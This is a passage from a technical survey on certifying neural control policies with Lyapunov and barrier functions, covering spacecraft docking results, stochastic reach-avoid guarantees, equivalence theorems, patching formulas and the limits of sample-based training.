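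At each stage, the policy could also aim for the goal regions of all earlier stages. That would give it more ways to succeed, but the check would have to include every earlier certificate network. Mandal and colleagues therefore use only the previous certificate and the original docking region.

The table shows how many of five attempts produced a verified policy within the 12-hour limit, and the mean time of the successful attempts. Where several sequences of stages were tried, it gives the one with the shortest mean time.

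| Starting square (metres) | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Composed filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | not reported |
| −2 to 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | not reported |
| −3 to 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours |
| −4 to 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours |
| −5 to 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 hours |
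| −11 to 11 | not reported | not reported | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours |

The five stages start from squares that extend 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres from the target. The largest has more than 13 times the area of the largest square that a single certificate covered.

The results for composed certificates look somewhat better than they are. The success rates count only the last stage, and the times include only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage. For the largest square, the first stage succeeded in two of five attempts. The fastest complete sequence took 5.7 hours, assuming that five attempts at each stage run in parallel and the next stage starts from the first success. The certified region is also small compared with the original benchmark, where the spacecraft starts 150 metres away.

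The proof establishes that the spacecraft eventually docks, but its bound on arrival time is too loose to be useful because Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷. With β = 1 and c = 0, the bound would be ten million steps, whereas the simulated policies typically docked in 50 to 60.

It also does not show that the spacecraft comes to rest. The spacecraft may arrive at about 0.2 metres per second and, without braking, cross the docking square in three and a half seconds. This is harmless if the two craft connect on arrival. Otherwise one would need a local Lyapunov function, and a quadratic one cannot cover every permitted arrival. To cover them all, its level set would have to be an ellipsoid containing states on opposite sides of the target that move at the speed limit in the same direction. That ellipsoid would also contain states at the target that move slightly faster, which are unsafe.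 With a quadratic function, the goal region would therefore have to exclude the fastest arrivals.

### Later results

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, apply the same kind of certificate to docking and an inverted pendulum, and strengthen it to tolerate bounded perturbations. They use the largest ε for which training still succeeds, which is 0.01 for docking and 0.005 for the pendulum. If V is never below −10, the value they assign to goal states, the plant reaches the goal within 1,100 steps for docking and 2,200 for the pendulum. These bounds are loose, but far more useful than a bound of ten million. The method can also handle a nonlinear plant like the pendulum, because the verifier can use piecewise linear bounds for the trigonometric terms.

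*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) studies groups of vehicles that must reach their goal regions and stay there. The method keeps V and h separate and relies on a stable equilibrium inside each goal region to keep the vehicles there. Each vehicle has its own certificate, which accounts for its neighbours, so the verifier can check one vehicle at a time. A larger group can reuse these certificates without verifying them again if its vehicles have the same dynamics and matching neighbourhoods.

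They test the method in simulation on a line of four road vehicles and on four wheeled robots that must pass three round obstacles. The robots reached their goals without collisions. However, the theorem's stated guarantee is convergence from every state, and the loop argument shows that no continuous policy can achieve this around a bounded obstacle. The guarantee can therefore cover only part of the safe set in the robot task.

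### Plants with random disturbances

Random disturbances can make V rise even under a good policy, so the level sets of V are generally not invariant. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) instead proves that the plant reaches the goal region safely with at least a chosen probability p. Its V is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states. At every state outside the goal region where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V must fall by at least ε at each step.

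Until the plant reaches the goal region or V reaches 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is below its present value, so V stopped at the first of these events is a supermartingale. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Because the expected decrease is steady, one of the two events eventually happens with probability 1. The plant therefore reaches the goal region first with probability at least p.

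This requires a much larger gap in V between initial and unsafe states. For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 on unsafe states, whereas Mandal and colleagues need only 1.00001 for a plant without disturbances. The method cannot prove p = 1 if there are any unsafe states, because the required value would be infinite.

Composition also weakens the guarantee, because every stage can fail. If each of five stages succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the whole sequence is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only about 0.95. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a similar supermartingale argument.

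More recent work extends these certificates to other plants and time horizons. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural policies and certificates together for plants that follow stochastic differential equations, where random disturbances act continuously. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change over time and covers both finite and infinite horizons. It uses sum-of-squares polynomials for the policy and the certificate because neural certificates are still hard to verify.

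## Whether one function can prove all that two can

The merged function W gives the simpler proof, but the pair V and h is easier to design. On closed and bounded safe sets, the pair can prove very little that W cannot.

### The equivalence theorem

As before, C is the set of states with h ≥ 0, which is compact and contains the origin in its interior. The functions f and g in the plant model are continuously differentiable, and the input can be arbitrarily large. Quartz and colleagues state that the following are equivalent:

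- There is a strictly compatible pair V and h for C.
- There is a continuously differentiable function W, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, for which C is exactly the level set W ≤ 1 and the edge of C is exactly where W = 1. At every state of an open region containing C, except the origin, some input makes W decrease.

To obtain W from the pair, they also assume that the plant can be controlled smoothly near the origin. This means that either a linear feedback stabilises the linearised plant with V as its Lyapunov function, or arbitrarily small inputs are enough to make V decrease there.

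Their paper proves only that the pair yields W, but the converse has a short proof. Given W, let V = W and h = 1 − W. Any input that makes W decrease makes V decrease and h increase, so the pair is strictly compatible.

The proof of the harder step starts from the blended policy described earlier, which makes V decrease everywhere and h increase at the edge of C. Under this policy, each trajectory that converges to the origin, except the one that stays there, crosses the edge of C exactly once. It cannot cross twice because h increases at every crossing, so the trajectory can only enter C.

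A trajectory that is inside C now, but not at the origin, must have entered C at some time in the past. For any given distance, there is a fixed time after which every trajectory that started in C is within that distance of the origin. A trajectory that had always been in C would have had unlimited time to converge, so it would already be at the origin.

Let e(x) be the state where the trajectory through x crosses the edge, in the future if x is outside C and in the past if x is inside. Now take any Lyapunov function V for this closed loop and define

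W(x) = V(x)/V(e(x))

The denominator is constant along each trajectory, so W decreases whenever V does. W equals 1 on the edge. It is smaller inside, because V has fallen since the crossing, and larger outside, because V has yet to fall to its value at the crossing.

The off-centre disc from the discussion of level sets is a simple example. The plant is x' = −x, and C is the disc of radius 0.55 around (0.45, 0). Trajectories run straight to the origin. With V = ‖x‖², the state (0.5, 0) has its crossing at (1, 0) and the state (−0.05, 0) has its crossing at (−0.1, 0), so W = 0.25 at both states. In general, W is the square of the scaling factor used as the Lyapunov function in that earlier discussion.

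Even if the linear condition holds, this W may not be continuously differentiable at the origin, contrary to a claim in the proof by Quartz and colleagues. Suppose the closed loop is x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −5x₂, C is the unit disc and V = x₁² + 2x₂². Then the slope of W grows without limit as the state approaches the origin along the curve x₂ = x₁⁵. Replacing W with W³ fixes this example and leaves the level set W ≤ 1 unchanged. The theorem still holds, because Quartz and colleagues use the same kind of rescaling when they assume only that small inputs are enough.

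The theorem implies that using two functions does not avoid the limits of W. If C has no W, then no V and h are strictly compatible on it. For any pair, either V cannot decrease at some state, or at some state on the edge of C no input makes V decrease and h increase together. Choosing another pair can change where this happens but cannot prevent it.

### What two functions can still do

The word "strictly" leaves a small gap between the two methods. One example is the damped spring x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂, with the closed unit disc as C. Let h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Then h' = 2x₂², which is never negative. h and the spring's Lyapunov function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² together prove that every state in the disc stays there and converges.

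No single W can have exactly this disc as its level set. At the state (1, 0), the plant moves in the direction (0, −1), along the edge of the disc. W would be constant along the edge, so W' would be 0 at that state. The pair allows this motion because the barrier condition only requires h' ≥ 0 at the edge, but the pair isn't strictly compatible at (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

This loss hardly matters in practice. The function W = x₁² + 0.02x₁x₂ + x₂² decreases everywhere except at the origin, and its level set at 0.99 lies inside the disc and covers 99% of it. A smaller cross term brings the share as close to 100% as desired. The pair also has no safety margin at (1, 0), where even the smallest outward disturbance would push the state out of the disc.

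The difference is larger for unbounded safe sets. For x' = −x with the bound x₁ ≤ 1, we saw that no W exists under the original definition. But V = ½‖x‖² and h = 1 − x₁ are compatible, since V' = −‖x‖² and h' + h = 1. Mestres and Cortés conclude that the conditions under which they can guarantee W also guarantee a compatible pair, but that a compatible pair can exist without those conditions.

For unbounded sets, the choice of h matters. In one of their examples, the plant is x₁' = x₁x₂ + 1 and x₂' = −x₂ + u, and the safe set is x₁ ≥ 0. The plant moves inwards at every boundary state, whatever the input, but h = x₁ is not a control barrier function. For a fixed positive x₁, h' = x₁x₂ + 1 becomes arbitrarily negative as x₂ falls, so no function a of h alone can bound it from below. The function h = x₁e^(x₂) describes the same set and satisfies the condition, because its derivative under u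 = 0 is e^(x₂), which is always positive.

Mestres and Cortés also propose a more general remedy, which lets a depend on both h and the distance from the origin. A suitable h then exists for every safe set that some Lipschitz policy keeps invariant, provided the set can be described by a smooth function whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary.

### Why separate policies for safety and stability are not enough

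A converse theorem shows that a certificate exists, given what the plant can do. The most useful one would assume that some policy keeps the plant safe and that some policy, possibly another, stabilises it. One could then design for each goal independently and know that W exists.

Mestres and Cortés show that these facts alone are not enough. Their plant is x₁' = −x₁u and x₂' = −x₂u, which can move only towards or away from the origin. Near the state (0, 5), the edge of the safe set is an arc of the circle of radius 1 around (−1, 5). The policy u = 0 keeps the plant safe by holding it still, and u = 1 brings it to the origin from every state. But from (0, 5), the plant can move only along the x₂-axis, which touches the circle there and otherwise lies outside it, so the plant must either stay still or leave the safe set.

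At (0, 5) no input makes h increase. Mestres and Cortés therefore add the condition that some policy makes h increase strictly at every boundary state. They claim that if C is compact and this condition holds, and if some policy, possibly a different one, stabilises the plant from all of C, then W and a strictly compatible pair both exist.

This theorem cannot be right as stated. Let x' = u, and let C be the disc of radius 10 around the origin with a hole of radius 1 around (2, 0). One policy can point strictly into C at both edges, and another, u = −x, stabilises the plant from every state. The theorem's conditions therefore hold, but by the loop argument neither W nor a strictly compatible pair can exist because of the hole.

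The theorem still fails if C has no holes. Suppose that C has a bent arm, so that a straight line from a state in the arm to the origin leaves C, and that the plant can again move only towards or away from the origin, except for a small inward push near boundary states where the edge runs in that direction. Both policies still exist. But from most states in the arm, the plant can never change direction, so it cannot leave the arm safely.

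The proof joins a function that decreases under the stabilising policy to −h, which decreases under the safe policy, and then smooths the result where they meet. There, the gradient of the smoothed function is a mixture of the gradients of the two original functions, and there may be no input that makes the smoothed function decrease.

The theorem becomes true if a single policy both brings every state of C to the origin and makes h strictly increase at every boundary state. The construction W(x) = V(x)/V(e(x)) then applies, with the same rescaling at the origin if necessary. If the policy keeps C invariant but sometimes lets the state move along the boundary, Mestres and Cortés prove that a compatible pair still exists for compact C, though it may not be strictly compatible. The damped spring in the unit disc is such a case.

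### Joining V and h with an explicit formula

The formula W(x) = V(x)/V(e(x)) is hard to use, since one would have to trace each trajectory back to the edge of C. In *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Liu and Fitzsimmons give a formula that needs no trajectories. Let H = 1 − h, which is 1 on the edge of C and smaller inside. Near the edge H describes the safe set exactly, and near the origin V has the right shape. They therefore use V in the middle of C, H at the edge, and a mixture in between:

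W = (1 − b)V + bH

The weight b rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across a band along the inside of the edge, where h lies between 0 and some small ε. In the band, they use

b = exp(1/ε² − 1/(ε² − h²))

This is 1 at the edge, where h = 0, and approaches 0 as h approaches ε.

Strict compatibility provides, at each state on the edge, an input that makes both V and H decrease. Because the inequalities are strict and C is compact, such an input also exists at every state of the band if ε is small enough. To show that the same input makes W decrease, let p be the rate at which b rises with H, which is never negative. The product rule gives

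W' = (1 − b)V' + (b + p(H − V))H'

V' and H' are both negative. If V ≤ H, both coefficients are nonnegative and at least one is positive, so W' is also negative.

The condition V ≤ H matters because b changes across the band. If V were much larger than H, W would fall from V to H towards the edge, so it would increase as the plant's state moved inwards. Multiplying V by a small enough constant prevents this without changing the states or inputs for which V decreases. Liu and Fitzsimmons scale V so that its maximum on C is 1 − ε, which is the smallest value of H in the band. This scaling also keeps W at or below 1 throughout C.

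For the off-centre disc with ε = 0.3, the band is a ring between 0.46 and 0.55 from the disc's centre. V = ‖x‖² has a maximum of 1 on the disc, so the scaled function is 0.7‖x‖². Under x' = −x, both 0.7‖x‖² and H decrease throughout the ring, and W certifies the whole disc. The largest level set of V that fits inside the disc covers only 3% of it. But the formula can make W very steep. On the side where the disc's edge is closest to the origin, W rises from almost zero to 1 over a distance of 0.09.

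The scaling can also weaken the controller. Where the plant's own motion does not change W, Sontag's formula for a single input gives an input proportional to the slope of W. If V has to be scaled down by a large factor, the resulting policy can be very weak in the middle of C.

This argument proves the equivalence without either of the assumptions about the origin that Quartz and colleagues make. Those assumptions are still useful for obtaining a policy that is continuous at the origin. Using the patching formula still requires first finding V and h and proving that they are strictly compatible, and the resulting W certifies exactly the set that the pair already certified.

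### Removing the input from the compatibility check

The solver that Liu and Fitzsimmons use searches for states that violate an inequality, but it cannot also search for a suitable input at each of these states. They therefore use Farkas' lemma to eliminate the input from the condition to be checked, as in the sum-of-squares method.

At a given state, V' = A₁ + B₁u and H' = A₂ + B₂u, where A₁ and A₂ are the rates without input and B₁ and B₂ are the effects of the input u. If μB₁ + (1 − μ)B₂ = 0 for some μ between 0 and 1, the weighted average μV' + (1 − μ)H' equals μA₁ + (1 − μ)A₂ for every u. If this average is zero or positive, V' and H' cannot both be negative. By Farkas' lemma, the two conditions can conflict only in this way.

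The solver therefore looks for a state on the edge and a weight μ for which the input cancels and the weighted average is not negative. If none exist, the pair satisfies the joint condition at every state on the edge. At the stuck point behind the round obstacle, the dynamics are x' = u, and the derivatives are V' = 3u₁ and H' = −2u₁. Weighting V' by 0.4 and H' by 0.6 cancels the input and gives an average of zero, which proves the conflict.

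In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, Liu extends the test to plants with limited inputs. For a single input between −1 and 1, his condition is equivalent to

μA₁ + (1 − μ)A₂ < |μB₁ + (1 − μ)B₂|

for every μ from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the most that any permitted input can reduce the average. If the inequality fails for some μ, no permitted input can make that average negative, so V and H cannot both decrease.

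Liu's version of the test has a separate multiplier for each input limit, so the solver has more variables to search over. The patching formula needs no change, because a permitted input that makes both V and H decrease also makes W decrease. Explicit formulas similar to Sontag's then give a policy that respects the limits.

### Two verified examples with limited inputs

Safe bounds often consist of several constraints, H₁ ≤ 1 to H_N ≤ 1. The maximum of these functions describes the safe set exactly, but it has kinks. Liu and Fitzsimmons replace it with a smooth approximation:

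H = (1/τ) log(e^(τH₁) + … + e^(τH_N))

H is never smaller than the maximum, so the set H ≤ 1 lies inside the safe bounds. H exceeds the maximum by at most (log N)/τ, so a larger τ gives a closer approximation to the maximum.

The first example is the earlier test system of Dai and colleagues, θ' = u and γ' = −sin θ − u, with the same input limits and unsafe states. The safe bounds also keep θ between −π and π and γ between −3 and 4. Liu uses τ = 4.5 and V = θ² + 2γ².

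For this V, it is possible to check the Lyapunov condition by hand. We have

V' = (2θ − 4γ)u − 4γ sin θ

At every state, either u = 1 or u = −1 makes the first term zero or negative. If θ and γ have the same sign, the second term is negative. If they have opposite signs, the first term is −(2|θ| + 4|γ|), which is larger in magnitude than the second. If one of them is zero, only the first term remains, and it is negative. V can therefore decrease at every state with |θ| < π except the origin.

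The barrier condition is harder to satisfy. At θ = 0 and γ = −2, on the edge of the safe set, the function sin θ + cos θ + γ + 1 does not change whatever the input, so an exact description of the safe set fails the strict condition there. The smooth approximation avoids this problem because the other limits, including γ ≥ −3, add a small contribution that does depend on the input. On the edge of the approximate set at θ = 0, H' ≈ 0.011u, so a negative input makes both H and V decrease, though H decreases only slowly.

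H cannot serve as the Lyapunov function by itself because it takes negative values and its gradient is zero at a state near (0.13, 0.94). Liu joins H to V with ε = 0.5 and scales V down by a factor of about 78.

The second example is a power converter with three state variables, a voltage and two currents, and two inputs limited to the range −2 to 2. In scaled units, the voltage must stay between −0.8 and 0.2, and the currents must stay within a disc of radius 1.2. V is again quadratic and comes from a standard linear controller for the linearized plant.

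The compatibility checks took 166 seconds for the first system and 75 seconds for the converter. For the same systems without input limits, Liu and Fitzsimmons needed 0.42 and 0.59 seconds on a different computer. Liu attributes the increase to the extra variables.

In both examples, the certified region is visibly larger than the best one Dai and colleagues obtained with sums of squares, though Liu gives no areas. For the first system, the comparison is fairer than the earlier one by Liu and Fitzsimmons, who allowed unlimited inputs while Dai and colleagues limited theirs to between −1 and 1.

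The larger region in this comparison comes from a better h, so the comparison does not show that one function is better than two. Dai and colleagues used a quadratic h for the first system, while the smooth maximum can follow the shape of the safe bounds more closely. With the smooth maximum as h, V and h would certify the same region without being merged.

The smooth maximum does not always satisfy the barrier condition. When it fails, Liu and Fitzsimmons take a failing boundary state from the solver and cut it off with a flat constraint, tilted slightly from the boundary there. They rebuild H and check it again, and repeat this until the solver finds no more failures or they reach a maximum number of cuts. The procedure succeeded on another two-variable system, but it is not guaranteed to succeed on every system.

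### Finding the largest region of safe convergence

The patching formula requires choosing C in advance, and a cautious choice leaves out states that the policy could have handled. Another approach computes the largest possible region directly. For a fixed policy, let D be the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the origin without touching the unsafe set. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) extends Zubov's equation for the region of attraction to derive a function W that is below 1 exactly on D.

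They begin with a cost that accumulates along each trajectory. A typical choice for the cost per unit of time is

ω(x) = ‖x‖²/h(x)

which is zero at the origin and grows without limit near the unsafe set. Let V(x) be the total cost from x onwards. If the trajectory converges safely, V is finite. If it never converges, the cost keeps accumulating at a positive rate, and V is infinite. V is also infinite if the trajectory reaches the unsafe set, provided that ω grows fast enough there.

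For example, for x' = −x with the safe set |x| < 1, the cost ω = −x² log(1 − x²) grows too slowly near the edge of the set. V approaches only ½ there, so it cannot be used to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. With ω = x²/(1 − x²), V = −½ log(1 − x²), which becomes infinite at the edge.

An infinite V is difficult for a neural network to represent, so Meng and Liu compress it into the range from 0 to 1. One option is W = 1 − e^(−kV) with a positive constant k. Since V' = −ω, this gives the equation

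W' = −k(1 − W)ω

with W = 0 at the origin and W = 1 on the edge of the safe set. In the example with x' = −x and k = 2, the solution is simply W = x².

The cost ω is still infinite at the edge of the safe set, so they multiply both sides of the equation by h. The right-hand side becomes −k(1 − W)‖x‖², and the left-hand side describes a plant that follows the same paths but slows to a stop at the edge. The modified equation has the same solution, and one can solve it on a simple box that contains the whole safe set.

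Meng and Liu train a neural network to satisfy this equation and then use a solver to check that W decreases under the original closed loop. They test the method on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, with one or two disc-shaped obstacles, and on a model of two connected power generators with up to four obstacles. For the oscillator, training took about 600 seconds, and verification took 700 seconds with one obstacle and 300 with two.

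A single W can exist despite the obstacles because D also leaves out the states whose trajectories run into them. The verified level sets were larger than the best ones from a quadratic Lyapunov function but smaller than D. Near the edge of D, W is almost flat and close to 1, so small errors in the network can change the sign of W'.

For a fixed policy, one function can in theory certify every state from which the system converges safely. The exact solution may have kinks, so Meng and Liu use a weaker notion of solution that does not require a derivative everywhere. Kinks are harder to avoid when the policy has not been chosen yet. If the system can pass an obstacle on either side, the lowest possible cost typically has a kink at the states where both routes have the same cost.

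The 2026 paper by Meng and Liu on control Lyapunov-barrier functions treats this case, using a Zubov equation to characterise the largest region from which some choice of inputs brings the plant safely to the origin. It allows W to be nonsmooth. The result assumes that safety and stabilization are compatible, and it is still an open question whether that assumption is necessary.

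## Whether training on sampled states is enough

Meng and Liu trained a network for W and then used a solver to check it at every state. Many researchers skip the solver check. They train a policy and a certificate together on sampled states, test the result in simulation, and assume that the conditions also hold between the samples.

Training on sampled states has several advantages. Checking a condition at one state takes little computation even for a plant with many state variables, while exhaustive checks slow down rapidly as variables are added. Sampling also works for plants whose equations contain a neural network, where sum-of-squares methods can't be used. The conditions also guide training, because a violation shows at which state W or the policy is wrong, whereas a reward only scores whole runs.

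### A loss built from the conditions

In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) train a single function W. It must be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, at most a constant c on safe states and greater than c on unsafe states. At every state except the goal, some input must achieve W' ≤ −λW, where λ is a positive constant. If W meets these conditions and the controller always applies such an input, a plant that starts in a safe state never enters an unsafe one and converges to the goal exponentially.

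With the goal at the origin, the training loss is the sum of four terms:

- W(0)²
- a₁ times the average of [ε + W − c]₊ over the safe samples
- a₂ times the average of [ε + c − W]₊ over the unsafe samples
- a₃ times the average of r·[ε + W' + λW]₊ over all samples

[z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a sample that meets a condition adds nothing to the loss. The first term pushes W toward zero at the goal. The next three penalize, in order, safe states where W is too high, unsafe states where it is too low, and states where it falls too slowly. The small constant ε, typically 0.01, makes the penalties slightly stricter than the conditions, in the hope that the conditions will also hold near each sample. W needs no penalty for negative values because it is a sum of squares.

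The fourth term needs an input to compute W', and a second network supplies it. The factor r is the amount by which even the best input misses the decrease condition. It is zero wherever some input meets the condition, so training does not change W at states where only the second network is at fault. In operation, a quadratic program replaces this network and picks the input closest to that of a simple nominal controller. (The full loss averages the fourth term over several versions of the model, for example with different masses.)

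### Seven simulated tasks

Dawson and colleagues compared their controller with robust model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and allows for bounded disturbances. The predictive controller updated its input every 0.1 or 0.25 seconds. The table gives the share of simulated runs that stayed safe or, for the planar quadrotor, the share that reached the goal without a collision.

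| Task | State variables | Learned W | Predictive, 0.1 s | Predictive, 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor hovering near the ground | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone with a learned model of ground effect | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Segway passing under an obstacle | 4 | 100% | 21% | 11% |
| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | 83% | 53% | 0% |
| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | 100% | 39% | 15% |

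The learned controller needed 4 to 19 milliseconds to compute an input on a laptop, while the predictive controller needed 173 to 337. The 0.1-second version of the predictive controller was too slow to run in real time, so the simulation had to be paused while it computed. Dawson and colleagues also tried to find a certificate with sums of squares, but the search did not converge with polynomials of degree up to 10.

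The other two tasks were to keep a car on a path of unknown curvature. With a five-variable model of the car, the largest tracking error was 0.75 for the learned controller and 1.51 for the predictive one. With a seven-variable model that includes sideslip, it was 1.03 for the learned controller and 0.16 for the predictive one. Both certificates used 125,000 samples, enough for a grid with about 10 points per variable in the five-variable model but only about 5 in the seven-variable model. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the number of samples needed for a given performance grows with the number of state variables.

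The safety rates are limited evidence of safety. In the first two tasks of the table, every run started from the same state and only the mass varied, so a rate of 100% doesn't show that the controller is safe from other starting states. The predictive controller was also at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation of each plant. In the obstacle tasks, however, it had a safe reference path to follow, while the learned controller had to find its own path.

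### Obstacles that rule out a valid W

For at least two of the three obstacle tasks, no W can meet all the conditions. The Segway's obstacle is a small disc at the height of the upright Segway's top. To pass it, the Segway has to lean at least 26 degrees forwards or backwards. The combinations of position and tilt at which the Segway touches the disc form a bounded patch surrounded by safe states. The unsafe set includes every velocity, so it is unbounded, and Braun and Kellett's theorem does not apply directly. But the loop argument still works with position and tilt alone, because a loop of motionless states around the patch cannot shrink to the goal without crossing the patch.

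The satellite task has the same problem. Its inner unsafe region is three quarters of a disc around the target, and the satellite can circle this region at a safe distance. The argument also applies to any obstacle that the planar quadrotor can fly all the way around. The Segway and the satellite stayed safe in every simulated run, but no continuous policy can bring them to the goal from every safe state.

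The training loss can reach zero even when no valid certificate W exists. For the plant x' = u with unlimited inputs, some input achieves W' ≤ −λW wherever the gradient of W is nonzero. Around a single obstacle, the condition may fail only at one saddle point, and a random sample has probability zero of landing exactly on that point.

Dawson and colleagues checked their conditions on fine grids over two-dimensional slices of the state space, usually with the other variables set to zero, and found states where the conditions fail. The decrease condition failed by at most 0.00019 for the hovering quadrotor and by up to 0.073 for the planar one. In most tasks, the quadratic program can relax this condition at a penalty so that it always returns an input. With a single function W, relaxing the condition loses the guarantee of safety as well as convergence, because both proofs rely on the same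 inequality.

They argue that such violations are harmless because they are small and rare. In support, they cite the theory of almost Lyapunov functions, which allows V to rise in small regions. A trajectory may then overshoot for a while, which shrinks the certified set, but the trajectory still converges. They acknowledge that good simulations do not replace verification.

Any theorem of this kind has to rule out a second equilibrium inside the region where a condition fails. For example, the plant gets stuck at a single point behind Braun and Kellett's obstacle on the axis when it starts anywhere in a wedge of states. The size of the region is therefore a poor guide to how many trajectories fail.

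### Limits on expected cost

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that the constrained Markov decision process is a standard model for limiting the expected total cost of violations.

Chow and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Lyapunov functions to enforce such limits. Here a Lyapunov function L is an upper bound on the expected cost still to come. Without discounting, the condition is

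L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x⁺)]

where d(x) is the cost at state x and E is the expected value. If L at the starting state is within the limit, so is the expected total cost. Chow and colleagues construct L by linear programming and prove that their method always returns a policy that respects the limit. L proves nothing about convergence, though, because it can stay constant wherever d is zero.

If the plant and policy are deterministic, this L could still give an invariant safe set. Suppose L is nonnegative and each violation has a cost of 1. Then L never rises along a trajectory and is at least 1 at every violation, so no trajectory that starts with L < 1 can reach a violation.

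This argument fails in the usual setting. When the motion or inputs are random, L only has to avoid rising on average, so it can still jump much higher on a single trajectory. The limit also usually applies to the cost averaged over starting states, so a policy can meet it and still fail every time from some of them. Discounting also reduces the weight of later violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.007 to the cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow it.

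Dawson and colleagues tried constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm of this kind, on two of their tasks. The satellite reached its goal but violated the safety constraint on the way. The Segway learned to balance when trained without the obstacle, but when they added the obstacle to training, the Segway failed to balance and hit the obstacle.

### Both conditions as constraints on the policy

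*NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit on total cost with conditions at each state. It extends soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. An added network learns a Lyapunov function L, the expected discounted sum of future distances from the goal. The policy must satisfy L(x⁺) ≤ (1 − β)L(x) for some positive β, together with a discrete-time barrier condition. If the Lyapunov condition held at every state, L would shrink geometrically, and the distance from the goal would shrink with it, because L is at least the distance at the next step.

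The barrier condition may involve states several steps ahead, so that it can handle limits on position, which a force affects only after a delay, as in the cart-pole example. Another network learns a model of the plant and predicts the one to three future states used in the conditions.

Zhao and colleagues enforce a condition by summing its violations over a batch of recorded states and adding μv + ½ρv² to the loss, where v is the sum. After each round of training, μ increases by ρv and ρ also grows, so a violation that persists adds more and more to the loss. In their tests, this method led to far fewer violations during training than the more common method, which has no squared term.

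The Lyapunov and barrier conditions can conflict near an obstacle. If the plant has been stuck for some time, a backup policy trained only on reward and the barrier condition takes over. It hands back control once the plant has moved far enough away or a time limit has passed. This switching gives the controller memory, which the loop argument does not rule out, but Zhao and colleagues do not prove that the switching ends.

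They tested the method in simulation on a wheeled robot, a line of cars, a small aircraft and a quadrotor. With barrier functions given in advance, the average safety cost per episode at the end of training was 0.00 for the robot and the cars and 0.66 for the aircraft. Constrained policy optimization had costs of 4.99 for the robot, 63 for the cars and about 921,000 for the aircraft, which was so high partly because the aircraft drifted far outside its bounds. A method that filters the policy with barrier functions was as safe as theirs for the robot and the cars, but its reward on the aircraft task was 82, compared with 1,498 for theirs.

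If no barrier function is available, the method learns one, H, from violations. Each violation gives a negative signal D, every other state gives zero, and H is the expected discounted sum of these signals. H is therefore zero exactly at the states from which the policy never causes a violation. With this H, the final safety costs were 0.51 for the robot, 0.28 for the aircraft and 0.09 for the quadrotor.

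Zhao and colleagues prove that the set of states where H is zero never shrinks from one policy update to the next and converges to the largest possible safe set. The theorem assumes that each update solves the constrained problem at every state, but the algorithm takes gradient steps on batches of recorded states. They acknowledge that it usually finds only a local optimum.

A network that approximates H can also easily get the sign wrong, because H is zero throughout the safe set and can be almost zero outside it. For the aircraft, D is −0.1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead would make H about −0.0007.

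Kushwaha and Biron still list the validity of approximate certificates among the open problems for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning. They also list distribution shift, in which the plant visits states outside the training data. In recent work, Long and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their certificates on samples but relied on an exhaustive check for the proof.

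### What can hide between samples

A system with one state variable shows how random samples can miss a serious failure. Let the state range from −1 to 1, and let the closed loop be x' = −x except in an interval of width 0.001 around x = 0.5, where an error in the policy pushes the state upwards. V = x² then rises in less than 0.05% of the range, but every trajectory that starts above the interval comes to rest in it, so a quarter of all starting states never reach the origin. With 1,000 random samples, there is about a 61% chance that none falls in the interval, in which case the training loss would be zero.

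Simulating whole trajectories would reveal this error much sooner. A quarter of them get stuck, so the chance that 20 random trajectories all miss the trap is 0.3%. But trajectories do not help find a saddle point behind an obstacle, because almost none of them end there.

### What statistical bounds promise

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, learn certificates from whole trajectories. They do not need to know the plant's equations, only its states and their rates of change. They draw N starting states at random and look for a V that meets its condition with a margin γ along all N trajectories. If they find one, their theorem bounds the probability that V fails somewhere along a new random trajectory. The bound holds with any chosen confidence below 100%, and its main term is proportional to

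k (log N)³/(γ²N)

where k is the number of parameters in V.

For neural networks, this formula gives weak guarantees. A network with five inputs and two layers of 64 neurons has about 4,500 parameters. Even if γ and all the constants in the bound were 1, 125,000 trajectories would give a bound of about 59, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about five billion trajectories.

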